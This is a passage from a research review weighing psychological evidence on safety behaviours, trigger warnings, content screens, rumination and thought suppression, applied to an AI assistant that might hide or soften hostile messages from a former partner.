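| – for other problems | 10 | −0.16 | −0.35 to 0.04 |
| – when people must use them | 25 | 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.11 |
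| – when use is optional | 5 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.38 |
| Keeping precautions rather than removing them | 5 | 0.44 | 0.21 to 0.67 |

Safety behaviours seemed to help slightly while people could still use them, but the advantage disappeared when everyone was tested without them. Similarly, a study that finds filter users calmer while the filter is running doesn't show whether they would also be calmer with it off.

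The gap between 0.05 for adding precautions and 0.44 for removing them may partly reflect the kind of precaution studied. Researchers who added precautions mostly gave people something unfamiliar, such as a radio or a beekeeper's hat, often for less than an hour, whereas those who removed precautions asked people to give up their own habits. People have had years to credit an old habit with keeping them safe, so it ought to block more learning than an unfamiliar object. Lancaster tried to test this by comparing precautions chosen by participants with those chosen by researchers and found no difference, but only three comparisons involved precautions that participants had chosen.

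The studies of removal also covered different problems. Four of the five comparisons concerned social anxiety, and the fifth panic disorder. A socially anxious person who stops rehearsing sentences and avoiding eye contact is likely to be better company, so part of the benefit may come from better conversations. In one of these studies, people who dropped their precautions made a better impression on others. Something similar could apply to the woman who reads only summaries of her former partner's messages. If her replies miss his tone and annoy him, the filter would be making their exchanges worse as well as preserving her fear.

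The other differences in the table are less certain. Lancaster tested eight possible explanations for why adding precautions helped in some studies and harmed in others, and with so many tests one or two may appear to matter by chance. The difference between optional and compulsory use fell just short of statistical significance. Small studies that favoured adding precautions also seemed more likely to be published, which would make precautions look more benign than they are. Telch, whose group produced several of the results showing harm, supervised Lancaster's dissertation.

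Both meta-analyses predate the tarantula trial. Plaisted, Waite and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD*, reviewed 29 studies of young people and found preliminary support for dropping safety behaviours. None of the review's significant findings, on this or any other way of improving exposure, had been replicated with the same method and at the same time point. How exposure works is also unsettled, and *Mechanisms of change in exposure therapy for anxiety* (2025) sets out a research agenda for finding out.

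### Contact, duration and control

Whether the precaution prevents contact with the feared thing seems to matter most. In a 2015 experiment by Amanda Goetz and Han-Joo Lee, 67 students touched an object 15 times, believing it was contaminated. Some held it through a tissue, some used hand sanitiser after each touch and some did neither. According to Blakey and Abramowitz, the sanitiser group later completed more steps of a contamination test than either of the other groups. The tissue group also lost less fear than the sanitiser group. Goetz and Lee tested people on the same object they had practised with and did not follow them up. Nearly all research on precautions taken after contact involves people prone to protective rituals, most often those with OCD or health anxiety.

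Hiding a message, or replacing it with a summary, is like using the tissue. Showing the woman the whole message and then helping her recover from it, perhaps by drafting a reply or silencing the thread for the evening, would be like using the sanitiser. Warnings and blurs fall in between, since they let her read the message but make it easy to avoid.

A softened rewrite is harder to classify, because it exposes her to the message but not to the part she dreads. The closest comparison is an experiment on spider fear, in which Telch and Plasencia put a transparent box over the spider so that some students could see it but it couldn't get out. These students later reported more fear when interacting with a spider than students who had faced it without a box, and about as much as untreated students. Softened messages may likewise leave the woman's fear intact.

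The evidence on duration is weaker. The tarantula trial suggests that people can recover while making limited use of safety behaviours under a therapist's supervision. This is mildly reassuring about a filter that expires after a week or loosens in stages, but it is not evidence about one that runs indefinitely. A filter in its first month resembles the borrowed gloves, whereas one that has run for three years is more like the habits in the removal studies, where the harm was clearest.

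The evidence on user control is the weakest and the most surprising. Optional precautions may do more harm than compulsory ones. Lancaster suggests that people who choose to use an aid may take it as proof that they can't manage without it. If so, a "hide this" button that a user presses when she feels unable to cope would be worse for her than a filter that someone else imposes. But the idea rests on five comparisons, and neither chamber trial found a difference in outcome between optional and compulsory use, so it would be a poor reason to stop anyone from turning a filter off.

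### A precaution without a treatment

Every participant in these trials received exposure, and the trials varied only how it was done. Everyone in the tarantula trial, for example, was going to face a tarantula. A filter's user may never see the unfiltered message, so the small average effect of adding precautions to exposure therapy doesn't show that filtering is harmless without the therapy. She also has no therapist to work out what she fears, set a date for facing it and check that it is safe. That check matters because an angry former partner may be dangerous, unlike the spider and the chamber used in the trials.

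Fewer than a quarter of the studies in Lancaster's review tested people who met diagnostic criteria, and many of the others tested students with strong fears. Exposure that is meant to exclude precautions can also include one that goes unnoticed. In *Making Sense of Non-Response*, a study of people with OCD who had not benefited from exposure, one participant said they hadn't felt afraid during the exercises because the therapist made them feel safe. An AI assistant can keep giving this kind of reassurance for years, after treatment would have ended.

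There is less evidence from everyday life, because most research on reducing safety behaviours has taken place in treatment (Gorman, 2023). Blakey and Abramowitz describe an exception, in which Brett Deacon and Danielle Maack asked students to take extra precautions against germs every day for a week, such as disinfecting their hands after touching a door handle. By the end, the students feared contamination more, avoided more and rated the threat as greater, whether or not they had been fearful at the start. Individuals can differ widely from such averages. When van Dis and colleagues pooled three laboratory studies with 213 participants, about a quarter of those who took precautions against a harmless cue came to expect more danger from it.

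The students in the germ study had to clean their hands repeatedly, and each cleaning could have reminded them of germs. A filter that works silently gives its user fewer such reminders, though one that announces "3 hostile messages hidden" every morning may give her more.

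## Experiments on trigger warnings and blurred images

A morning notice that reads "3 hostile messages hidden" works much like a trigger warning, and psychologists have run experiments on trigger warnings since 2018. They have also tested sensitive-content screens, which Instagram and other platforms use to blur an image and display a warning until the user chooses to see it.

Supporters hope that warnings help people prepare for distressing material or avoid it. Researchers test whether warnings help people prepare by showing everyone the same material and warning only some of them. Testing avoidance requires a different experiment, in which people can decline to look.

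### When everyone sees the material

Sanson, Strange and Garry (2019), in *Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful*, ran six experiments with 1,394 people, some psychology students in New Zealand and the rest online workers, nearly all American. The researchers described the experiments as studies of comprehension or learning and did not mention upsetting content. About half the participants then saw a trigger warning, for example that a video might contain graphic footage of a fatal car crash. Everyone went on to read a violent short story or watch a short public-service film. Each film had a harsher and a milder version, such as one in which a speeding driver crashes and another in which he or she narrowly escapes.

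The warnings changed what people expected. In the one experiment that measured this, warned participants expected the film to be more negative (5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7) than the others did (3.2). But afterwards the two groups felt much the same. On a scale of negative feelings from 10 to 50, warned participants scored 0.25 points higher, or 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.08 to 0.13). The scale could detect real differences, since people who saw the harsher films scored about 4 to 9 points higher than those who saw the milder ones.

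Participants also read an article about atoms or cells and pressed a key whenever the story or film came back to mind. Warned participants pressed it about 0.25 fewer times on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a questionnaire, they rated such thoughts as less frequent by 0.12 standard deviations, which the researchers consider a trivial difference. The results were similar among people with a history of trauma.

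A warning could plausibly have had a larger effect in either direction. It might prompt people to manage their emotions, for instance by reminding themselves that actors staged the crash. Or it might act like a list of a drug's side effects, which can lead patients to report more of those symptoms. Sanson and colleagues found little sign of either effect, though the two could have cancelled out.

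Trigger warnings were originally meant for trauma survivors. Jones, Bellet and McNally (2020), in *Helping or Harming?*, randomly assigned 451 survivors to read passages from world literature with or without warnings. They found no evidence that the warnings helped, even among people with a PTSD diagnosis or people whose trauma matched the passage. The warnings led survivors to see their trauma as more central to their identity.

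That side effect could matter because people who hold this view tend to have stronger PTSD symptoms, as *Sending Signals* (Pratt, Jones and colleagues, 2025) points out. But this is a correlation, and the experiment did not show that warnings make symptoms worse. If an assistant marked every message from a former partner as a possible reminder of abuse, it would repeat the warning hundreds of times, and nobody knows whether the effect would build up.

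An earlier experiment by the same three researchers suggested something similar. Sanson and colleagues report that people who received warnings came to think that they and others were slightly more vulnerable to emotional harm from future trauma. This resembles the way anxious patients infer danger from precautions. Sanson and colleagues doubt that all the findings would survive a correction for the number of tests. The experiment also excluded anyone with a history of extreme distress, about half of those who started it.

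### Twelve reports combined

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled 12 reports of research up to early 2022, 11 of which had concluded that warnings were ineffective. The effect sizes in the table come from a January 2022 preprint, as summarised by Life in Mind under the same title. The numbers of studies come from *Caution*, an Association for Psychological Science article about the published version, so they may not match the effect sizes exactly.

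| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (σ) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress after seeing the material | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Anxiety between the warning and the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The result for distress is the most precise of the four. At the favourable end of the interval, a warning reduces average distress by 0.05 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice. Warnings do not seem to reduce comprehension.

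Anticipatory anxiety, felt between a warning and the material it warns about, is the only outcome that clearly changed. An increase of 0.43 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the unwarned group to about its 67th percentile, but the interval is wide, so the true effect could be small or large.

The result for avoidance comes from studies that let people decline to look, and it is less settled than it appears in the table. In the published version, Bridgland and colleagues call the findings mixed. Some studies found no effect, and others found that warnings made people more likely to engage with negative material. In one of the latter, people choosing between articles with and without warnings tended to pick those with warnings, according to the British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?*.

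Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* reports that the sample had more than 7,000 participants and that 142 of the 144 effect sizes came from samples that included trauma survivors. The common complaint that researchers tested warnings on people who didn't need them therefore has little force.

A stronger complaint is that most of the studies lasted a single session and measured reactions immediately, as The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a review by three suicide-prevention researchers, points out. The participants were also mainly Western adults. An assistant that screens messages might issue dozens of warnings a week for years. At that rate, a brief rise in anxiety that hardly matters once could become a burden, or people could stop noticing the warnings. The pooled studies can't show which would happen.

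### The wait before the picture

The experiments in *A nervous wait* (2023) separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the material behind it. In one, 203 people watched a mock Instagram feed of 60 pictures for five minutes. A third of the pictures were negative, and the researchers covered these with Instagram's blur and warning for one group and with plain grey squares for the other. Participants could not remove the covers, so none of them saw the negative pictures.

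Anxiety rose by 0.39σ in the group that saw the warnings and by only 0.02σ in the group that saw the grey squares. When asked, 47 of the 104 people in the grey-square group said that the squares covered negative images. Among people who believed the same about the warning screens, anxiety had risen by 0.48σ. This suggests that the difference between the groups didn't arise only because people failed to guess what the squares covered.

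This experiment is the closest to a filter that hides a message and leaves a placeholder. It suggests that a neutral label such as "message hidden" may cause less anxiety than a warning about hostility. But unlike the squares, the screens carried a warning and let blurred shapes show through, and either difference could have caused the anxiety. The pictures also had no connection with the volunteers, whereas a woman who sees a placeholder under her former partner's name can probably guess what it covers.

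In a further experiment, 220 people saw 20 negative pictures that they couldn't avoid. Half of the participants saw a five-second warning screen before each one. Anxiety rose steeply and by similar amounts in both groups. The data were about six times as likely if the screens had no effect on anxiety as if they increased it. For negative mood, the ratio was only about two, which is weak evidence that the screens had no effect. Waiting for the pictures did not reduce the reaction to them, and any anxiety the wait caused was small by comparison.

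One reason the wait after a warning doesn't help people prepare seems to be that they don't use it for that. In an article for Heterodox Academy, Bridgland and her co-authors describe a study that asked people what came to mind when they saw a warning related to their most distressing experience. Most did not mention any helpful way of coping. In other work cited in *A nervous wait*, people initially spent less time on warning screens than on neutral ones. Typical warnings describe how someone might react but not what to do about it.

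Bridgland now doubts that better warnings are the answer. In an interview for *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* (Dolan, 2025), she says that several attempts to improve them have failed and that she is looking for ways to help people after they have seen something distressing. That approach resembles the hand sanitiser in the contamination experiment, and it would also help with upsetting material that arrives without warning.

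### When people can look away

Most people don't look away. When researchers let volunteers browse a mock Instagram feed, about 85% uncovered the first screened image they met and 52.7% uncovered every one, according to *A nervous wait*. (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, give the same 85% for an earlier experiment with a single image.)

In one of the experiments in *A nervous wait*, 263 people browsed for five minutes, came across an average of 20 screened images each, and uncovered 71% of them. About one person in twenty left every image covered. The researchers had already excluded 34 people who said they had uncovered images because they thought the task required it, so that belief does not explain the high rate.

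Everyone in this experiment saw screens, so it cannot show how much of the rise in anxiety the screens caused. People who uncovered a larger share of the images became slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.14). Those who felt worst may have stopped uncovering images, which would make the correlation understate any harm from looking.

The screens do not seem to work any better for the vulnerable people they are meant to protect than for other users. In a survey reported in *The Dark Side of Curiosity* (Takarangi, Bridgland and Bellet, 2020), 80% of Instagram users said they would uncover a negative image, and those with signs of poor mental health were especially likely to say so. *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* reports that the screens do not deter users with more severe symptoms, and Simister and colleagues found the same when people saw a series of screens. Much of this research comes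 from one group at Flinders University in Australia, so replications elsewhere would be valuable.

The same group also asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to record each day for a week the trigger warnings they saw on social media and what they did about them. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning chose to view the content, according to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning*. People with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely than others to avoid the content.

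The 90% figure apparently refers to people who looked at the content at least once, so the share of warnings that people ignored must have been lower. Dolan reports that only about half the participants saw any warnings that week, and those who did saw about four on average. Of those who saw warnings, about 11% always avoided the content, more than a third always looked, and roughly half looked only some of the time, although most of that last group looked far more often than not.

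*Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) surveyed German students about how warnings affect them and other people. The students liked warnings and wanted teachers to use them, but their beliefs did not match the meta-analysis well. According to Pratt and colleagues, 42% of the students thought that warnings reduce negative reactions to distressing content.

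People seem to predict their behaviour better when the question is concrete. Among Instagram users, 80% said they would uncover an image, which is close to the 85% of a different group who uncovered the first one in the mock feed. Asking users whether they would like warnings is therefore a poor way for an assistant's designers to learn what users will do with them. Showing users a covered message and asking whether they would open it might work better.

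### Curiosity and the missing description

More than half of the young people in the diary study who looked said they did so out of curiosity. The Independent quoted one of them as saying, "Sometimes my brain wants to be triggered, so it grabs my attention more."

Bridgland offers two explanations in Flinders University's account of the study. One is a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which putting something off limits makes it more tempting. The other is that many warnings are vague, sometimes just the letters "TW", so people know that something disturbing is there but have to look to find out what it is. Negative information may also seem more valuable than everyday information because it is unusual.

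A warning that describes an image gives people some of the missing information but leaves the image just as forbidden, so it should reduce looking only if the information gap is part of the attraction. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) reports that in earlier experiments, people viewed negative images less often when the screen described them. This favours the information-gap explanation, but a simpler possibility is that some people skipped an image because they learned from the description that it showed something they particularly disliked.

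A description could also frighten people, so the researchers ran two experiments on its emotional effects. In the first, they showed people screens with a brief description, a detailed one or none. Anxiety rose about as much with a brief description as with none, but rose more with a detailed one. In the second, people saw a single screen, with or without a brief description, and could uncover the image. Those who did were about equally distressed by it either way. Most people uncovered the image, so a brief description does not reliably deter people from looking.

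For the Friday message, the equivalent of a brief description is "Insults, and a question about Friday". A detailed description would add that the insults concern three years of lies, which would reveal most of what it was meant to protect her from. The comparison has limits, because she has a practical reason to open the message and nobody had one to open a photograph. An assistant could remove that reason by showing her the question about Friday in full and describing only the rest. Her curiosity about what he said about her might still be stronger than curiosity about a stranger's accident.

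A vague warning may do more harm than none. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hannah Willems and colleagues showed 143 healthy adults a 12-minute film with scenes of physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident. Before the film, one group read a warning that described the violence and the reactions it might cause, another read only that the content might be distressing, and a third saw only an age restriction. Anxiety was about the same across the groups, both before and after the film.

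Over the next three days, however, people given the vague warning recorded more unwanted memories of the film than people given the detailed one. The group given only an age restriction showed no such increase. The researchers suggest that people who sense a threat but don't know what it is keep watching for it, which makes the memories come to mind more easily. Overall distress did not differ between the groups, so the extra memories may not have troubled people much.

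This seems to conflict with the finding that detailed descriptions raise anxiety, but one experiment measured anxiety after a series of screens, while the other counted memories over several days after a single film. The small reduction in intrusive thoughts that Sanson and colleagues found also came from warnings that named the content, though it is too small to be strong evidence.

In *How to Design a Trigger Warning*, a conference abstract covering two studies, Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues (2026) conclude that warnings work best when they specify both the content and the emotional reactions it may cause. Bridgland and her co-authors had argued in their article for Heterodox Academy that rewording was unlikely to help, because studies had already tried many versions with similar results. In the film experiment, at least, the detailed warning did better than a vague one, but it did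 not make people less anxious than no warning did.

### What a null average leaves open

Some readers of the meta-analysis have concluded that people should stop using warnings. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that a negligible overall effect doesn't rule out a benefit for some people. He values warnings before violent news footage because such images haunt him and can give him nightmares.

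His objection is arithmetically sound. If warnings lead ten people in a hundred to skip a picture that would have kept them awake, and ten others to open one they would otherwise have scrolled past, the overall rate of avoidance stays the same, although the warnings have helped some people and perhaps harmed others. Studies that show everyone the material cannot detect the benefit of skipping, because the volunteers can't use the warning to skip anything.

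There are signs of such selective use in the diary study, where the people who sometimes looked away gave reasons that sound sensible. Dolan reports that some avoided particular subjects such as animal cruelty or death, some weren't interested, and a few found the material overwhelming or at odds with their mood.

Researchers have looked for benefits among the people most likely to have them. Warnings did not reduce distress in survivors with PTSD or in those whose trauma matched the passage, and vulnerable people in the diary study did not avoid more than others. If some people use warnings well, it does not seem possible to identify them by diagnosis. Bridgland and her co-authors would not welcome more avoidance by people with PTSD, because it runs counter to treatment for the disorder.

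Another objection is that volunteers in a laboratory have agreed to see upsetting material, so people who would have heeded a warning may never have enrolled. Ethics boards often require consent forms to mention distressing content, so even the "unwarned" group has had a kind of warning. Bridgland herself calls laboratory studies "inherently coercive". The objection does not apply to Sanson and colleagues, whose participants did not know that anything upsetting was coming and whose results were similar to those of other studies. It also does not explain the results of the diary study, in which people were scrolling through their own feeds. It applies more strongly to the mock Instagram experiments, where looking at pictures was the whole task.

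Warnings might also be worth giving as a courtesy, whether or not they reduce distress. Some educators argue that a warning shows students the teacher cares about them. Pratt and colleagues tested this with 738 American undergraduates, who watched short videos of an instructor introducing a lecture on PTSD. The instructor began with a trigger warning, a statement that the classroom was a safe space, both, or neither.

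The trigger warning had no overall effect on how trustworthy the instructor seemed or how safe students would feel in the class. The data were inconclusive on whether it affected how much the instructor seemed to care about students. The safe-space statement had the benefits supporters expect of warnings, raising ratings of the instructor's concern for students by 0.41 standard deviations and students' sense of safety by 0.23. But it also made the instructor seem more liberal and more in favour of censorship. Adding a trigger warning to the statement weakened its benefits.

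The wording may explain part of the difference. The trigger warning told students that they might have a distressing reaction, while the safe-space statement told them they were free to "disengage as necessary". An assistant could likewise remind a user that she can wait until tomorrow to read a message, which would be more useful than telling her that it may upset her. But the experiment changed the label and the permission together, so it can't show which mattered.

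After a trigger warning, women rated the instructor as more benevolent and men rated the instructor as less benevolent, a difference the average again concealed. Pratt and colleagues urge caution about this result because it was one of many comparisons.

Despite the weak effects, 88.6% of these students thought teachers should give trigger warnings. The 15 social media users interviewed for *Understanding Social Media Users' Perceptions of Trigger and Content Warnings* were also mostly positive about them. People may like to know what is coming, which would be a reason to warn them even if they feel no better afterwards. In the violent-film experiment, however, people felt highly respected whether or not they had received a warning, so leaving one out does not seem to offend them.

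Some uses of warnings have little to do with managing emotion. The Mental Elf gives the example of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians, for some of whom seeing the name or image of a person who has died breaks a cultural prohibition. A warning helps them observe the prohibition, a benefit that a questionnaire about distress would not measure. *Trigger warnings in medical student education* reports that some teachers in medical schools, where students can't avoid difficult subjects, believe warnings help students attend. If they are right, warnings can increase students' exposure to those subjects.

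### From a warning to a hidden message

Studies of warnings are weak evidence about filters that hide things. People can still look after a warning, and most do, so the studies of distress compare people who saw something after a warning with people who saw it without one. A filter that hides a message changes whether the person sees it at all. In the mock Instagram experiments, the pictures caused far more anxiety than the screens did, so a filter that hid the pictures would probably have spared people more distress in the moment than any warning could.

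By the same reasoning, these studies do not show that hiding content is harmless in the long term. The button experiments suggest that fear lasts when people never test it, and someone who reads a warning and then looks is testing it. Even if warnings prove harmless over many years, that might only be because people ignore them.

The effect of curiosity also depends on the kind of filter. If the software hides a message behind a placeholder that opens with one tap, most users may well tap it, and the filter becomes little more than a warning. If the software hides the message without a placeholder, the user has nothing to be curious or anxious about. A person who chooses her content settings in advance decides before any particular message has aroused her curiosity, so she might choose quite differently.

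The most relevant people in this research are those who consistently looked away. In the diary study, they made up about 11% of the roughly 130 people who saw a warning, or about fourteen. The researchers did not measure how anyone felt after looking or avoiding, so it isn't known whether those fourteen were better off.

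## Studies of rumination, thought suppression and repeated bad news

A person who avoids reading a message may keep thinking about it. For example, a woman who hides her former partner's insults may spend the evening wondering what he wrote. Most psychological studies of this kind of brooding, called rumination, have not involved messages.

### Eight minutes of dwelling on feelings

In 1991, the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema proposed the response-styles theory, which holds that people who respond to a low mood by ruminating stay depressed for longer than people who turn their attention elsewhere. *Rethinking Rumination* (2008), a review of the theory, finds good evidence that rumination makes thinking more negative, impairs problem solving, keeps people from doing what they need to do and reduces the support they get from others.

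Nolen-Hoeksema and her colleagues tested the theory by making some people ruminate. *The Potential of Wearable Sensors for Detecting Cognitive Rumination* describes their procedure. Participants work through 45 prompts, such as "think about what your feelings might mean", in eight minutes, while a comparison group directs its attention outward. The prompts are neutral because the researchers expected people in a low mood to supply the gloomy thoughts themselves.

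Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2009) report that rumination consistently leads to a worse mood than distraction does among people who start in a low mood, but not among other people. If eight minutes of questions about feelings simply led people to report worse feelings, people in ordinary moods should have reported them too. In experiments by Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998), students in a low mood also recalled more negative memories after ruminating.

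*Rumination Versus Distraction* reports that in the early studies, distracted participants became less sad while ruminating participants stayed about as sad as before. Rumination may therefore prolong a bad mood more than it creates or deepens one. The paper also reports that the difference between the groups disappeared when people did the tasks in pairs, so results from people thinking alone may not apply to conversations with a friend or a chatbot.

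These results suggest that a user's mood when a message arrives may matter as much as its wording. The same insult might occupy the woman for much longer on a bad evening than on a good one. But the experiments measured mood only within a single session, and the participants were dwelling on their own feelings rather than on something another person had written to hurt them.

### Brooding and later depression

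Ciesla and Roberts (2007) list studies with longer follow-up, in which rumination predicted how severe people's depression became, how long it lasted, whether they recovered and whether they had new episodes. *Rethinking Rumination*, however, concludes that rumination predicts the onset of depression more consistently than its duration. This fits a little awkwardly with a theory meant to explain why some low moods last. Rumination does help to predict duration in combination with other negative habits of thought.

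Depressive symptoms may also lead to rumination. In a study by Huffziger and colleagues, as reported by PsyPost, rumination predicted later depressive symptoms in the general population, and symptoms predicted later rumination. Among people recently hospitalized for depression, rumination did not predict how they fared, but a habit of distracting themselves predicted fewer symptoms. For them, having a distraction may matter more than removing one subject of brooding.

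Meta-analyses have found a medium to large association between rumination and depressive symptoms, according to *Indecisiveness moderates the relationship between rumination modes and depressive symptoms* (2025). But people with worse troubles have more to brood about, so the size of the association does not show how much better they would feel if they brooded less. The laboratory experiments show cause and effect, but only over a period of minutes.

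### "Why me?" and "what next?"

People also solve problems by going over them, so not all repeated thinking is harmful. The psychologist Edward Watkins argues that whether it helps or harms depends partly on how abstract it is. In *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders*, he argues that repetitive thought does harm when it combines negative content with an abstract style.

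Abstract thinking focuses on why something happened and what it means. *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences* explains that such questions encourage people to settle on sweeping, negative explanations. Concrete thinking focuses on the details of what happened and how, which makes it easier to find something to do. *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking* (2025) gives "why is this always happening to me?" as an example of abstract thinking and "what can I do next?" as an example of concrete thinking. It also reports that the worries of people with generalised anxiety disorder were more abstract than other people's, and became more concrete after cognitive behavioural therapy. This change may have helped them recover, or it may have come with recovery.

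The two halves of the Friday message fit this distinction well. "Three years of your lies" is a judgement of her character, and reading it may lead her to ask why he hates her or whether he is right. To answer the question about the children, she only has to check a calendar. A summary that includes only the question might therefore encourage the more useful kind of thinking. But if she sees the label "Insults, and a question about Friday", she knows that he has attacked her but not how, so she can ask little about the attack except abstract questions.

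### Brooding as a way of not looking

Margaret Stroebe and her colleagues, who study grief, proposed that rumination can be a form of avoidance. A widow who keeps asking whether she could have prevented her husband's death may be keeping her mind off the more painful fact that he is dead. Nolen-Hoeksema, by contrast, had once called rumination "the polar opposite of avoidance and denial", because people who ruminate keep returning to their troubles.

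The disagreement affects which treatment is likely to help. Distraction should help if rumination means facing a loss too often. But if rumination is a way of not facing the loss, distraction adds to the avoidance, and the widow may do better with something like exposure therapy.

*Is Rumination after Bereavement Linked with Loss Avoidance?* (Eisma, Schut and colleagues, 2014) looked for signs of avoidance in the eye movements of 54 bereaved people, half of them heavy ruminators and half light ones. In each trial, a photograph of the person who had died and one of a stranger appeared side by side for ten seconds, each paired with a word. The dead person's photograph with a word such as "death" represented the reality of the loss. The researchers expected heavy ruminators to glance at this pairing quickly and then avoid it.

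The quick glance did not appear in the first 1.5 seconds. Over the remaining 8.5 seconds, heavy ruminators looked at the picture of the dead person paired with a loss word for an average of 5.5 seconds, compared with 6.5 for light ruminators. They looked longer than light ruminators at the stranger paired with a negative word such as "sad" (3.0 seconds against 2.0). These differences remained after the researchers controlled for symptoms of depression and grief, which were much higher among the heavy ruminators.

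This is weak support for Stroebe's idea. Only 44 people provided usable data. The p-value of 0.04 for the main comparison matches a one-sided test, and the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.09. Heavy ruminators also spent about two thirds of the time looking at the person they had lost, so they did not avoid looking altogether. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show whether people brood to avoid the loss or avoiding the loss makes them brood.

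In an earlier experiment that Eisma and colleagues describe, researchers had students either ruminate or relax, and then imagine the death of someone they loved. Among students who seldom brooded in daily life, heart rate rose less after ruminating than after relaxing. Ruminating made no difference for habitual ruminators, and the researchers suggested that this group may have started brooding in either condition.

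Eisma, Janshen and de Haan (2025), in *Rumination, Hopelessness, Behavioural Avoidance and Psychopathology Symptoms After Bereavement*, studied avoidance of activities. They gave questionnaires to bereaved adults and found that those who ruminated more had more symptoms of depression and prolonged grief. The results were consistent with rumination making people feel hopeless, which then leads them to withdraw. This fits both sides of the argument, because Nolen-Hoeksema later accepted that brooding could lead to inactivity but still denied that it was a way of avoiding thoughts.

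If Stroebe is right, a filter might remove the messages without reducing the woman's brooding. She could spend months asking why her former partner is so bitter, and so put off accepting that he is not going to change. His messages would be part of the evidence she needs to accept it. But this applies a theory about bereavement to a very different situation, and one bitter message is probably as good evidence as fifty.

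### The white bear

Someone who knows that an unread insult is waiting may try not to think about it. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues describe the best-known experiment on suppressing thoughts in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987). They asked 34 students to say whatever came into their heads during two five-minute periods and to ring a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. Half of the students tried not to think of the bear in the first period and tried to think of it in the second. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order.

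While suppressing the thought, students still had it more than once a minute. When later allowed to think of the bear, those who had started by suppressing the thought mentioned it or rang the bell 22 times on average, compared with 16 times for students who had been thinking of it from the start. Wegner later proposed that this rebound happens because suppression involves two mental processes. One searches for other things to think about, while the other checks whether the unwanted thought has come back, which keeps that thought easy to bring to mind.

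*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies of this kind. In the table, a positive number means that people who suppressed a thought had it more often, or had it more readily in mind, than people who deliberately concentrated on it.

| When researchers measured the thought | Effect (σ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression, with nothing else to do | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
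| During suppression, under mental load | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression (the rebound) | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

The rebound is small and may not be real. It was no longer statistically significant once Wang and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, although they warn that the correction is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. They also do not know whether a rebound lasts longer than about ten minutes. An earlier meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (2001), found a small to moderate rebound that was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, but few of its studies included such people.

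The findings on mental load may be more relevant to a busy parent. People with nothing else to do can keep a thought away quite well, but when they are stressed or doing another task, trying to suppress it can immediately make it come to mind more. A woman who is cooking dinner and helping with homework would find it hard to keep an unread message out of her mind. Only a few studies support this, and most of them inferred that the thought was present from indirect measures such as reaction times.

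Some conditions make suppression easier. In Wegner's second experiment, students who had one particular thing to think about instead of the bear showed a smaller rebound. *Taming the white bear* (2023) reports that people suppress a thought more easily, even under mental load, if they feel permitted to have it. A filter that lets users open a hidden message at any time may therefore leave them thinking about the message less than a filter that locks it away.

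People who say they often suppress their thoughts tend to have more symptoms of many disorders, which is partly why suppression is seen as harmful. But Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, points out that the most widely used questionnaire mixes questions about suppressing thoughts with questions about having unwanted ones. When researchers separate the two, symptoms are generally associated with having the thoughts, not with trying to suppress them. Studies of filters could have the same problem, because people who filter heavily may be more anxious as a result of receiving more hostile messages rather than as a result of filtering.

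### Practice at stopping a thought

Suppression has worked better in think/no-think experiments, in which people learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try to keep the second out of mind. Later they tend to remember the suppressed words less well than other words they learned but were not reminded of. One possible reason for the contrast with the white bear experiments is that the instructions never name the word to be suppressed.

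Niczyporuk considers this forgetting more reliable than the rebound, but she lists *Suppression-induced forgetting* (Wiechert, 2023), a preregistered replication, among the studies that did not find it. *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down* (Wolsink, Jacob and Merz, 2026) found that suppression did not slow people's later recall. The people who most need help may also benefit least. *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (2020) pooled 96 effects from 25 studies, and Niczyporuk reports that the forgetting was not significant in people with disorders or high scores on related traits.

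*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) tested whether practising thought suppression affects mental health. During the pandemic, 120 adults in 16 countries listed events they feared, events they hoped for and neutral events, with a reminder word for each. Over three days of online training, 61 of them practised suppressing their fears and 59 practised suppressing neutral events. They saw each event's reminder 36 times, for four seconds each time, and had to look at it and recognise the event without imagining it.

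The fears did not rebound. Immediately after training, only one participant in the whole study recalled more details of the suppressed events than before. Of the 61 people who suppressed fears, six found those fears more vivid, but five found fears left out of the training more vivid. The group that suppressed fears improved more on a combined measure of mental health than the group that suppressed neutral events, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

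Three months later, the groups no longer differed on the combined measure. People who had suppressed fears were still less depressed than before training, and those who had been most anxious at the start kept the largest gains. Several measures had improved among the 11 people in that group with probable PTSD. This is a very small sample, but the results give no sign that the training harmed them.

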